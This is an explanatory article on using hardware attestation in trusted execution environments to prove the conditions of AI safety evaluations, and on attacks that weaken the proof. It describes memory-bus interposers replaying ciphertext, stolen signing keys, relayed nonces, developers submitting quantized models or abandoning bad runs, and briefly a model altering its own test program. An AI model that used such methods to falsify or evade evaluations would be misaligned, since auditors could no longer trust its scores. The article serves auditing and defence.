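# What hardware attestation can prove about the conditions of an AI evaluation, and how physical attacks weaken the proof

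## How a processor signs a statement about the software it runs

A safety evaluation of an AI model consists of a set of questions or tasks, a program that gives them to the model, and a rule that turns the answers into a score. The developer runs the evaluation on a machine that an outside auditor does not control, often in a third company's data centre. The developer will not release the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, because anyone who has them can copy the model, and the auditor withholds the questions so that the developer cannot train the model on them in advance. The auditor receives only a score, and cannot tell from it which model was tested, whether the developer used the agreed questions, or whether somebody improved the result before sending it.

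Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a hardware-isolated part of the processor meant to keep the machine's operator from reading or changing what runs in it. In hardware attestation, the processor signs a statement that identifies the program, and anyone with the manufacturer's public certificates can check the signature remotely. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies this method to a research funder that scores proposals with a language model. The funder has to hide the model and its rubric from applicants but give an appeal board some evidence that the declared model did the scoring. Bicakci claims only that the signature can show that the approved model and rubric processed the unaltered proposal, not that the evaluation was fair or scientifically sound.

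RAND's short guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses "attestation" for assurances about a model's performance, fairness and robustness, so the word can mislead here. A processor signs hashes of the software it runs and gives no such assurance.

### What the enclave keeps out

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can read and rewrite the memory of every virtual machine it hosts. Anyone who controls the hypervisor can do the same. A TEE prevents this in two ways. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules, using a key that the operator's software cannot read. It also checks accesses to protected memory, so that other programs on the machine cannot read the plaintext still in the processor's caches.

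According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), AMD's design assumes a hostile hypervisor that can write to host memory, redirect addresses, pause or copy the guest virtual machine, and send it false interrupts. The design aims to stop the hypervisor from reading the guest's data or altering it unnoticed. It does not stop the operator from switching the guest off. This matters more for an evaluation than for most workloads, because an operator who dislikes how a run is going can end it and start another.

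Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single process. A programmer places the sensitive part of an application in an enclave, and the operating system stays outside. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. This larger kind of TEE is usually called a confidential virtual machine. Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that developers then no longer have to write their software specially for the enclave.

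Confidential virtual machines are more convenient than SGX enclaves but have a larger trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the signed statement to be true. With SGX, this base consists of the processor, its firmware, a few enclaves that Intel supplies and the application's own enclave code. A confidential virtual machine adds an operating-system kernel and its drivers, and an attacker can exploit a flaw in that kernel just as on any other Linux machine.

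Large models also need a graphics processor (GPU). In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) studied the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100 GPU, which requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU side. The virtual machine holds the code and data before they go to the GPU and has full rights to configure it, so anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. Much of the GPU's firmware is closed, so an auditor who accepts a GPU report relies on code that few people outside Nvidia have read. Gu and colleagues had to infer what several components do from patents and intercepted traffic.

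### From loaded software to a signed report

The statement rests on a measurement: a cryptographic hash of the software and settings loaded into the TEE. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one byte of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that gives the same one. On AMD's chips a small separate processor on the same die, the AMD Secure Processor, computes the measurement while it assembles the virtual machine. For each page of initial memory it calculates

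m(i) = SHA-384( m(i−1), SHA-384(page i), address, page type, permissions )

and the last value is the measurement. Each step takes in the value before it, so the same pages in another order, or at other addresses, give a different result.

In a typical launch, those pages contain the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel, a small start-up file system, the kernel's command line and the processor's initial state. This hash does not cover anything loaded later from a disk or over the network, which normally includes the weights of a large model. To record those later files, software that the hardware has already measured must hash them and add the results to a measurement register. A program can extend this register but cannot overwrite it, because each new value is a hash of the old value together with the new entry, so every entry affects all later values.

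The auditor starts the signing step by sending a nonce, a random value that nobody could have known beforehand. Software in the enclave passes the nonce to the hardware and requests an attestation report. An AMD chip writes the nonce, the measurement and the firmware versions into a record of about one kilobyte and signs it. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes an extra step in TDX. The TDX module, Intel's software for managing confidential virtual machines, first produces an unsigned report containing the nonce. A separate SGX enclave, the quoting enclave, then confirms that the report came from the same machine and signs it, producing what Intel calls a quote. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, the quoting enclave confirms the report's origin by checking a message authentication code, a short tag computed with a secret key.

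The auditor now has four things to check.

1. The certificate chain. The signature must verify under the attestation key, and that key's certificate must lead back to the manufacturer's root certificate. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of the root, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one, and to consult the manufacturer's list of revoked certificates.
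2. The measurement. It must equal a value that the auditor worked out in advance from the same components. This requires a reproducible build, in which two people who compile the same source get identical files. One timestamp inside a program is enough to spoil the match.
3. The firmware version. It must be no older than a minimum that the auditor sets, since old firmware may have known holes. An AMD report contains several version fields, and the one to test is the version from which the chip derived its signing key, which can lag behind the version that is running. The report also contains policy flags; the debugging flag must be off.
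4. The nonce. A match shows that the chip signed after the auditor sent the challenge, which rules out an old report presented as new.

A valid signature alone shows only that the report came from genuine hardware. The measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is trustworthy. If the developer builds a back door into the test program, the chip will still sign the correct hash of that program, so someone on the auditor's side has to read the source code of the program used to compute the expected value.

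### Whose key makes the signature

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that Intel burns root keys into the fuses of each processor and keeps a copy of one of them. From that copy, Intel computes the processor's provisioning certification key (PCK) and issues a certificate for it. In servers with several processors, the processors instead generate new random root keys for the whole machine, sometimes after it has left the factory. Intel's registration service receives copies of these keys and issues the certificates.

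The quoting enclave signs each quote with an attestation key that it generates. Another Intel enclave, the provisioning certification enclave, uses the PCK to sign the public half of that key. The chain runs from Intel's root certificate to the PCK, then to the attestation key, and then to the quote. Both enclaves run under SGX, so a TDX quote is only as trustworthy as the protection of SGX memory on that machine.

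AMD does not use the intermediate enclaves. Its root key signs a key for each processor family, the family key signs a certificate for the individual chip's key, and the chip's key, called the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK), signs the report. The Secure Processor derives the VCEK from a secret in the chip's fuses and the firmware versions, using a one-way function. A firmware update therefore gives the chip a new key, which a thief who had only the old key could not compute. Cloud companies that do not want customers to recognise individual chips can sign with a different key, the VLEK, whose certificate leaves out the chip's identifier. Either key works for ordinary customers, but an auditor who needs to know which machine ran the test should require the VCEK.

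Nvidia burns a device identity key into each H100 during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The device identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. Gu and colleagues counted five certificates between the attestation key and Nvidia's root. The GPU's report holds 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with reference values Nvidia publishes for each driver and firmware version. Those records describe the GPU's own firmware and configuration. They cannot identify the model a customer later loads into the GPU's memory, because Nvidia has no reference value for it.

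An evaluation on a GPU therefore produces two reports from two manufacturers, and the auditor needs a reason to believe they belong together. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes one way to join them. The virtual machine embeds the GPU's report, along with details of the node, in the user data field of its TDX quote, so Intel's signature covers both reports.

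### How a score gets under the signature

Stripped of vendor detail, every report has the same form:

R = Sign( k ; m, v, n, u )

Here k is the attestation key, m the measurement, v the firmware version, n the nonce, and u the user data, a few bytes that the software in the enclave can set freely. In AMD's format, n and u share one 64-byte field, which is too small for a results file but can hold a hash of one.

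Suppose the test program writes a file with the score, the model's answers and a hash of the question set. The program computes h, the hash of that file, and then d = SHA-384(n, h), which is 48 bytes long. It puts d into the field and requests a report. The auditor receives the file and the report, repeats the two hash calculations, and compares the result with d. If an employee has changed "refused 61% of dangerous requests" to "refused 91%", the file no longer hashes to h, and the comparison fails. To fix the mismatch, the employee would need the key k or a way to make the measured program sign again. Bicakci's design for grant proposals is similar. It uses a signed bundle that links the hash of the original submission, the hash of the cleaned-up text that the model read, the measurement of the model and rubric, a timestamp and the output.

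The chip copies the 64 bytes into the report without examining them, so it will sign the hash of a score whether the score is real or invented. The measured program connects the score to the model, so the auditor has to establish from the source code that the program computes the score from the model's answers and offers no way to type one in. Similarly, the nonce dates the signature, but only the program's code can tie that date to the date of the test.

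The same field also makes it possible to send secrets to the enclave securely. The enclave generates a fresh encryption key pair and puts a hash of the public key in that field. An auditor who has verified the report can then encrypt the questions so that only the enclave can read them, and the developer can do the same with the weights.

### Why the memory of large servers gives repeated ciphertext

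The first version of SGX, on desktop and small server processors, encrypted memory differently on every write, so even an unchanged value looked different each time. It also kept counters in a tree, in which each level protected the level below and the top was stored inside the processor, where an attacker couldn't reach it. The processor could check every read from memory against the tree and detect old data put back in place of new. This guaranteed that a read returned the latest data written to that location, a property cryptographers call memory freshness.

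The tree did not scale well because, according to Johnson and colleagues at Intel, each further level multiplied the protected memory by eight but also took up memory and added another fetch to memory accesses, which slowed programs down. Larger counters inside the chip would have helped only in proportion to the chip area they used. *SecScale* (2024) puts the practical limit for an enclave of this type at 128 to 256 megabytes, while a language model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes. Intel removed the tree from its larger server processors and switched to a simpler cipher mode, AES-XTS. According to an Intel support note, this increased protected memory from 256 megabytes to 512 gigabytes per processor, about two thousand times as much.

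AES-XTS mixes the memory address into the encryption, so the same data at two addresses look different. Nothing in it changes from one write to the next. The same data at the same address always give the same ciphertext for as long as the key stays the same, and this is deterministic encryption. AMD's chips have the same property. Take a 16-byte block in which a program stores a flag, with made-up ciphertexts:

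| Moment | Value the program writes | Ciphertext that travels to memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (start-up value) | 8f2a… |
| 2 | 1 | 3c71… |
| 3 | 0 | 8f2a… |

An observer on the wires does not have the key, but can see that the block at moment 3 holds the same value as at moment 1. Programs start in predictable ways, so the observer may well know that the value at moment 1 was 0, and therefore that the value at moment 3 is also 0. *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (Intel, 2026) describes this as building a dictionary for each 16-byte block. Software can pad its data with random bytes, but the padding takes up space and has to change on every write to be of much use. Constant padding only makes the dictionary larger.

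An attacker who can also write to the wires has a further option. After moment 2 the attacker puts 8f2a… back. The processor decrypts it without complaint, and a program that stored 1 reads 0. Some Intel servers can add a check value to each line of memory, computed from the ciphertext, the address and a secret key. That catches random tampering but not this trick, because the old ciphertext and its old check value still fit each other. Intel's own tables make the loss plain:

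| Protection against a physical attacker | Original SGX | Server SGX and TDX | The same, with check values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Altering memory | Yes | No | Partial |
| Putting old data back | Yes | No | No |

The vendors replaced the protections they had removed with others that work against attackers who have only software. Intel's servers mark whether each line of memory belongs to an enclave, and check at start-up that no two addresses lead to the same place in memory. AMD's processors keep a table of which guest owns which page, and newer ones can prevent the hypervisor from reading a guest's ciphertext. These defences act on requests that pass through the processor, so they don't stop a memory interposer, a circuit placed between a memory module and its slot, from reading the traffic after it leaves the processor.

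Neither company claims otherwise. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) responds to one such attack by stating that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigation. The RAND guide, by contrast, repeats a vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". That claim is wrong for current server processors, and an auditor who finds it in a developer's submission should strike it out. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) states that a fix would require changes to the encryption engine inside the processor, and calls waiting for them unrealistic.

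### Three assumptions

All four checks can pass on a false report. Passing them is evidence that the report is true only if three assumptions hold, and the auditor can't test any of these by examining the signature more closely.

The attestation key k must stay secret, because anyone with a copy can use an ordinary computer to sign a report containing any measurement, firmware version, nonce and user data they choose, and the signature will verify. Intel accepts that interposer attacks can reach the attestation keys of SGX, and Asad and colleagues cite a software-only attack that recovered the secret behind the signing keys on an older generation of AMD chips.

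Even if the key is safe inside the chip, the proof holds only if the signed hash describes the software that actually ran. It won't if an attacker can make the hardware record one program and run another, or can change the program in memory after the hardware has hashed it. An ordinary software bug has a similar effect if an intruder exploits it after launch, because the launch measurement stays the same.

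A signature proves that some certified chip produced the report, but not that the chip is in the machine being checked. An operator can forward the auditor's nonce to a different machine and return that machine's answer, and the nonce will still match. An AMD report may identify the chip, but it doesn't show where the chip is or who can open the case. Asad and colleagues state that the security model assumes the company hosting the machine won't attack it physically, but might attack it through the hypervisor. In an evaluation, the host may be the AI developer, which has the most to gain from a better score.

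This third assumption also determines how far a failure of the first one spreads. If the auditor accepts any chip with a valid certificate, a thief can use a key stolen from any machine to forge a result for an evaluation that never ran on that machine. Accepting only one named chip limits this risk to theft of that chip's key.

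## Running an evaluation inside an enclave

Even if all three assumptions hold, the auditor and the developer have to order the steps so that neither reveals a secret too early and the signature covers the right score. Several groups have built systems for this since 2024, and the systems follow much the same order.

### The order of the steps

1. Agree on the test. The two sides settle the test program, the scoring rule and the model's settings. The auditor fixes the questions and gives the developer a hash of them, which commits the auditor to that set without revealing it.
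2. Publish the image. The image is the file from which the enclave boots. It contains the operating system and the program that will receive the secrets. Both sides build it from the same source, confirm that they get the same hash, and publish the source and the hash.
3. Start the enclave. The program in the image generates a fresh key pair, and the private half never leaves protected memory.
4. Verify the report. The developer and the auditor each send a nonce and receive an attestation report whose user data contains a hash of the enclave's public key. Each makes the four checks separately, without relying on the other's verdict.
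5. Release the weights and the questions. The developer and the auditor encrypt them to the enclave's public key and send them in.
6. Run the test. The enclave decrypts both, hashes them and runs the test program.
7. Bind the result. The program hashes the nonce, weights, test code, questions and result together, puts the hash in the user data field and requests a second report.
8. Publish. The result and the report go into a transparency log, a public, append-only record in which anyone can detect a later deletion or alteration. The enclave then shuts down, and its private key disappears with it.

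Step 4 has to come before step 5 because an ordinary server can also generate a key pair and send out the public key. If a developer encrypts the weights to such a key, whoever runs the server can decrypt them, and a later check can't undo that. The auditor takes the same risk with the questions, which can't be made secret again once they leak.

Public-key encryption is too slow for a file of many gigabytes, so the sender uses it only to share a short key. From the enclave's public key pk, the developer computes

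(s, c) = Encapsulate( pk )

where s is a fresh symmetric key and c is a locked form of it that only the enclave's private key can open. The developer sends c along with the weights encrypted under s. The cipher also authenticates the data, so decryption fails if anyone changes the file on the way.

Each side learns from the first report which program is about to receive its secrets. That report shows only that the right program started, so a reader needs the second report to know whether it finished and what score it produced.

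### Binding a score to a model and a test

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, built an early version for small models. They ran a Python script in an SGX enclave that loaded a model and a test set, computed the accuracy and obtained the signature

Sign( H(model), H(test set), accuracy )

where H is a hash function. The script hashed each file while reading it into protected memory and then worked from that copy. Otherwise the machine's operator could have supplied one file for the hash and another for the test.

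Duddu and colleagues found that hashing and signing added at most 0.35% to the time of an accuracy test. Their baseline was the same test already running in an enclave, so the figure excludes any slowdown from the enclave itself. Their largest model had 14.7 million parameters, and a small language model with eight billion parameters is more than five hundred times that size.

Signing every answer with a separate hardware report added far more time in relative terms, between 39% and 3,955% for a single prediction. The increase was so large because the smallest model answered in under a millisecond, while a hardware report took between 23 and 32 milliseconds. The remedy was to have the enclave generate a signing key at start-up, obtain one hardware report for that key, and sign each answer with the key in less than five milliseconds. This arrangement would suit an auditor who wants a signed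 transcript of every answer.

In that system the model's owner also held the test data, so the enclave did not have to hide the questions from anyone. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds an auditor with secrets to protect. The provider doesn't release the weights, the auditor shows the test code and questions only to a regulator, and both load their material into an enclave on a third company's machine. The design has six goals.

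| Goal | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The report contains hashes of the weights and the model's code |
| Audit verifiability | The report ties the result to an approved version of the test |
| Confidentiality | The provider can't read the questions, and the auditor can't read the weights |
| Transparency | Anyone can look up the hashes of the image, model and test, and can rebuild the image |
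| Statelessness | Nothing from one user's session remains for the next |
| Output verifiability | A user can check that an answer came from the audited model |

Three protocols serve these goals. The preparation protocol is optional, for models too large to fit in the enclave that runs the test. The provider sends the full model, encrypted, to an enclave that quantizes it, storing each weight in fewer bits. The enclave hashes both versions, signs the pair of hashes, publishes the report and returns the smaller model, encrypted, to the provider.

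The signature proves that the agreed program turned one file into the other, but testing is needed to show whether the two files behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues argue that, with this signature, a provider can deploy the full model and convince others that the audit of the small one is a valid approximation, but the signature alone doesn't support that claim.

The audit protocol covers steps 3 to 8. After both sides have checked the first report and sent their material, the enclave runs the test code and the model in a sandbox, which keeps them from interfering with the program that hashes and signs. The test code outputs a single aggregated result. The developer should insist on this restriction and on a short, fixed format, because it never reads the test code, and a dishonest auditor could use that code to hide pieces of the weights in a long results file.

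There is a mistake here for implementers to avoid. In their text, Schnabl and colleagues state that the report binds the hashes of the model and the test to the result. In their printed listing, the enclave signs only the two hashes and publishes the result separately. Anyone who followed the listing literally would get a report that remains valid next to any score at all. The signature in *LAMINATOR* includes the accuracy, and an evaluation should do the same. With M for the weights, C for the test code, Q for the questions, R for the results file and n for the nonce, the user data should be

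u = H( n, H(M), H(C), H(Q), H(R) )

The published protocols also leave out defences against replayed messages, which Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge a real system would need. The nonce provides some of this protection.

The inference protocol lets a customer of an AI service check that the service is running the audited model, which a hash of the weights alone can't show. A new enclave downloads the earlier reports from the transparency log and includes them in its own first report. The provider loads a model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the audited one. The customer then sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a report that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A customer who receives a dangerous answer from a model with a good score can take that report to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

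The inference protocol is slow to start because it is stateless: every session gets a fresh enclave with empty memory, and the model must be copied in again. Copying even the small prototype model took up to two minutes. Few providers would accept that delay for a large public service, so the protocol is better suited to a regulator's spot checks.

Schnabl and colleagues also consider physical attackers, including people who take snapshots of memory or roll a virtual machine back to an earlier state, and rely on memory encryption to stop them. They name TDX and SEV-SNP as alternative platforms for the design, but memory encryption on both is deterministic and lacks freshness, so it doesn't give the protection they assume.

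### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that splits an isolated virtual machine off a rented one. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters, on CPU cores alone and quantized it to 4 bits per weight to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), articles to summarise (XSum), and chat messages that include attempts to provoke toxic replies (ToxicChat). They repeated the tests outside the enclave and on an Nvidia L40S GPU, where the model ran at 16 bits.

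| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only a tenth, from 2.04 tokens (words or parts of words) a second to 1.84. The price more than doubled because the enclave needed a machine twice as large, with half the machine's cores left outside the enclave.

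Schnabl and colleagues report that their system costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU. They get that figure by dividing $2.61, the price for ordinary processor cores without an enclave, by $0.12, the price for the GPU. The enclave itself costs $5.80, about 48 times the GPU price. At these speeds, a test that generates 100,000 tokens takes 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU.

The enclave did not cause the lower accuracy, since the same 4-bit model scored 52.6% and 48.6% outside it, and chance can move a score on 500 questions by about two points. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference from the GPU's 58.9% to quantization and different limits on input length. Formatting may also explain some of the difference, because the enclave's score rose to 57.4% when they excluded answers that the scoring program could not parse. The toxicity figures are too close to rank, since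 2.4% of 500 answers is twelve and 2.6% is thirteen.

A gap of seven points matters if the provider submits the quantized model for audit and deploys the full one. In a test of dangerous capabilities, such as help with building a weapon, a lower score makes a model look safer. Quantization could make the deployed model appear less capable than it is, even if every signature is valid. The auditor should require the test to run on the version to be deployed, or at least ask for both versions to be run on a public benchmark and compare the scores.

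Most of the slowness came from the choice of hardware. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 2 models on recent Intel server CPUs with built-in units for matrix arithmetic. Intel supplied the hardware and some of the funding. On one CPU, SGX reduced throughput by about 5% to 6% and TDX by about 6% to 11%. The 7-billion-parameter model produced each token in well under 200 milliseconds, or more than five tokens a second for a single user. The 70-billion-parameter model needed the memory of two CPUs and took longer than 200 milliseconds per token. Across two CPUs, TDX reduced throughput by 12% to 24%, partly because the chips encrypt the traffic between them and partly because the TDX driver ignored instructions about where to place data. So an auditor can test a small model on CPUs alone at a tolerable speed, but a large one needs GPUs.

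### A trial between organisations that kept secrets from each other

The prototype used a public model and three public benchmarks, so no participant's confidential material was at risk. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with a proprietary model and private questions. Its authors work at Google, the open-source software group OpenMined and the organisations that served as evaluators, so this is the participants' own account. In an earlier trial in 2024, OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute to test GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology data set.

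The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, evaluated Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave made up of a TDX virtual machine with one H100 GPU in Google's cloud. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. They came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

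Trask and colleagues follow the order above, with additions for code that one side wants to hide. One party starts the enclave and pays for it, and both verify its report. Each may first upload a mock model or mock benchmark so that the other can write code that fits. Then both upload their real material, review each other's code, and approve it. OpenMined's PySyft software runs the code only after both approvals, and the parties choose beforehand who receives the result. The only privilege of the party that started the enclave is that it can switch it off, so the auditor should take that role to prevent the developer from abandoning a bad run.

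Reviewing code is awkward if the code is a trade secret. A model's inference code may reveal its architecture, and an evaluator's analysis code may reveal how the test works. *Attestable Audits* relies on the sandbox in this case. Trask and colleagues instead let each side hide parts of its code, while a tool in the enclave verifies that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list contains operations such as adding two arrays of numbers, which can't open a network connection. The other side doesn't learn what the hidden code computes, but can be confident that it doesn't send the questions anywhere.

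The trial did not fully achieve this. Google's inference code used proprietary components, and rewriting them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering, so the enclave contained some code that AVERI could neither read nor check against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Trask and colleagues disclose two further gaps. Google publishes the source and expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, and an outside party has validated the build process, but no outsider can reproduce the build because it requires Google's private signing keys. The trial also relied on Google's own service to sign and verify the attestation report.

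Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. In this trial the cloud company, Google, also owned the model, and AVERI was trying to hide its questions from Google. Google ran the building, supplied the operating system's expected hash and checked the report. The secrecy of the questions therefore depended on Intel's and Nvidia's hardware and on Google's good faith. The arrangement still protects well against accidents. Questions sent through an ordinary interface can end up in a log and later in training data without anyone intending it. Here, somebody at Google would have had to attack the enclave deliberately to see the questions.

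The trial didn't produce a signed safety score. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's outputs themselves, and Trask and colleagues publish no scores. Anyone relying on the outcome would have to trust AVERI's scoring. For outsiders to verify a score, the scoring has to happen inside the enclave too, which is harder when people do the judging.

Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. They put the computing overhead below 5%, citing Nvidia rather than measuring it. They also speculate that if a model under test altered its own test program, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. That is wrong for a launch measurement, which doesn't change after the software has loaded.

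### Choosing the hardware

On Nitro, Amazon makes the hardware, signs the reports and runs the data centre, so an auditor who accepts a Nitro report relies on a single company. That is reasonable if the AI developer is just one of Amazon's customers and has no access to the building, but a poor choice if Amazon built the model or has a large stake in the developer. With TDX or SEV-SNP, Intel or AMD signs the report and another company hosts the machine, so to produce a false report the host must either collude with the chip maker or defeat the hardware on its own. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a trusted chip maker, but Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower.

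Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each reader can later decide which signature to trust. This makes a result harder to forge convincingly, but every additional enclave holds a copy of the weights and questions, and an attacker who breaks any one enclave can steal them. The method suits audits in which the parties worry more about false scores than about theft.

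For a large model, the options are either TDX or SEV-SNP, combined with an Nvidia GPU. The auditor needs to know what protects the weights once they leave the processor, and also needs to confirm that the GPU's report came from the same machine.

Gu and colleagues explain that code and data must end up unencrypted in the H100's memory because the GPU needs plaintext to work on. The GPU reserves most of that memory as a protected region, and the processor encrypts everything it sends there. Chrapek and colleagues consider the unencrypted memory a weakness of the H100 and rate processor enclaves as more secure. But the H100's memory is harder to attack with a memory interposer than a server's ordinary memory, which sits in slots. The H100's memory is inside the same sealed package as the GPU chip, with no slot where anyone could insert a circuit, and Gu and colleagues expect an attempt to open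 the package to carry a high risk of destroying the chip. The server's memory holds the virtual machine that controls the GPU, however, so the sealed package helps little if an attacker gets in through the server's memory.

Published accounts disagree on whether Blackwell, the generation after the H100, encrypts GPU memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that it does, but they had no Blackwell machine to test. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say the same in their introduction. However, their detailed list of what the hardware encrypts includes the link to the processor, the command channel and the links between GPUs, but not GPU memory. They measured almost no slowdown in computation, which is consistent with either unencrypted memory or very fast encryption. Until Nvidia documents the point, an auditor should assume that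 Blackwell's memory holds plaintext, as the H100's does.

A model too large for one GPU must send data between GPUs over Nvidia's NVLink connections. To use several H100s together, an operator puts them into a mode called Protected PCIe. Nvidia announced that one confidential virtual machine in this mode holds eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. Attestation then covers the switches too, but Nvidia left the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. Blackwell servers encrypt this traffic in hardware, for up to eight GPUs according to Nvidia.

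| | One H100 | Eight H100s, Protected PCIe | Eight Blackwell B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link from processor to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | Not used | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Plaintext in a sealed package | Plaintext in a sealed package | Accounts disagree |

Encrypted links between B200s also depend on the software. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one user found that the links didn't appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and another later reported success with driver version 590. The auditor should therefore set minimum versions for both the driver and the firmware.

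It is often simpler to avoid the links by running the model on one GPU. A 70-billion-parameter model that takes up 140 gigabytes is too large for an H100, which has 80 gigabytes, but fits on one B200, which has 183 usable gigabytes. Eight B200s hold about 1.46 terabytes, enough for a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight, but not at 16. Larger models need several servers, and Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode blocks the usual fast path for data between servers. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a next-generation rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 processors as a single protected domain.

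### What confidential mode costs on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, ran the same models on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential mode on and then off. They assumed the mode was secure and measured only speed, excluding start-up and attestation time.

| Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| One GPU, software as shipped | 34% to 39% |
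| Eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |

On a single GPU, the loss comes from the way software hands work to the GPU. Each instruction to start a piece of work crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer than usual. In one test, a common serving program sent about 185 such instructions for every step of text generation:

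185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

This delay lengthened each step from 4.5 milliseconds without confidential mode to about 6.8, cutting throughput by a third. Bundling the instructions into one recorded sequence removes most of the delay. A second delay occurs because confidential mode makes the program wait while each new token travels back to the processor. Normally, the GPU would already be working on the next token. A software patch moves that wait into the background. Chrapek and colleagues had measured a loss of only 4% to 8% on a single H100 with the same serving program. The fixed delay probably takes up a larger share of the time on a faster GPU, where each step is shorter.

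Encrypting the links between GPUs slows inference, and no patch removes this slowdown. Most of it occurs in the first phase of each request, when the model reads the whole prompt and the GPUs exchange a lot of data. The model then generates the answer one token at a time with little traffic between GPUs, so a longer answer spreads the initial delay over more tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight for the same model halved the loss from encryption to 1.5% and kept 94% of the speed.

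Safety evaluations fall at both ends of this range. A multiple-choice test, with its long prompts and one-letter answers, is at the high end. Its overhead is probably above the 14% in the table, since Asad and Grunseid tried no answers shorter than 256 tokens. A long task in which the model writes thousands of tokens should have an overhead of only a few per cent. Loading the weights also takes longer in an enclave. Data moved from processor to GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second instead of 51.6, so a 140-gigabyte model would take 40 seconds to load instead of three. These delays are too small to justify a developer refusing to use an enclave, or testing a quantized model in place of the one it deploys.

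## Checking which evaluation conditions the signature covers

At the end of a run, the enclave signs a report that identifies the weights, test code, questions and results by their hashes. The score also depends on other conditions. For example, a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each question, can make the model refuse more requests, and a low limit on answer length can make it fail tasks it would otherwise solve. The auditor has to work out what evidence the signature gives for each of these conditions. This analysis assumes for now that the hardware is sound, meaning that nobody has stolen a signing key or tampered with the memory.

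### Where the evidence for each condition comes from

The signature can cover a condition through the launch measurement or through a record that the measured software makes later. The auditor has to take the developer's word for anything outside the enclave.

| Condition | Source of the evidence | What the auditor should check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Recorded during the run | The hash covers every file that shapes the model, including add-on weights and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model |
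| Test code | Measured at launch if it is in the image; recorded if the auditor uploads it later | Somebody the reader trusts has read it |
| Questions | Recorded during the run | The program asked all of them |
| System prompt | Measured at launch if it is in the image; otherwise recorded | The record includes any template text around each question |
| Sampling settings | Measured at launch if they are in the image; otherwise recorded | The program reads them from one place only |
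| Tools | Measured at launch if they run inside the enclave; outside if they are online services | The program logs every request and reply |
| Network access | Firewall rules measured at launch; the other end of a connection is outside | The rules block everything the test does not need |
| Token budget | Measured at launch or recorded | The results state how many answers the program cut off |
| Number of runs | Each run recorded; the total is outside | A public log lists every start |
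| Scoring | Measured or recorded if a program in the enclave scores; outside if people or an online model do | The program handles unreadable answers as agreed |

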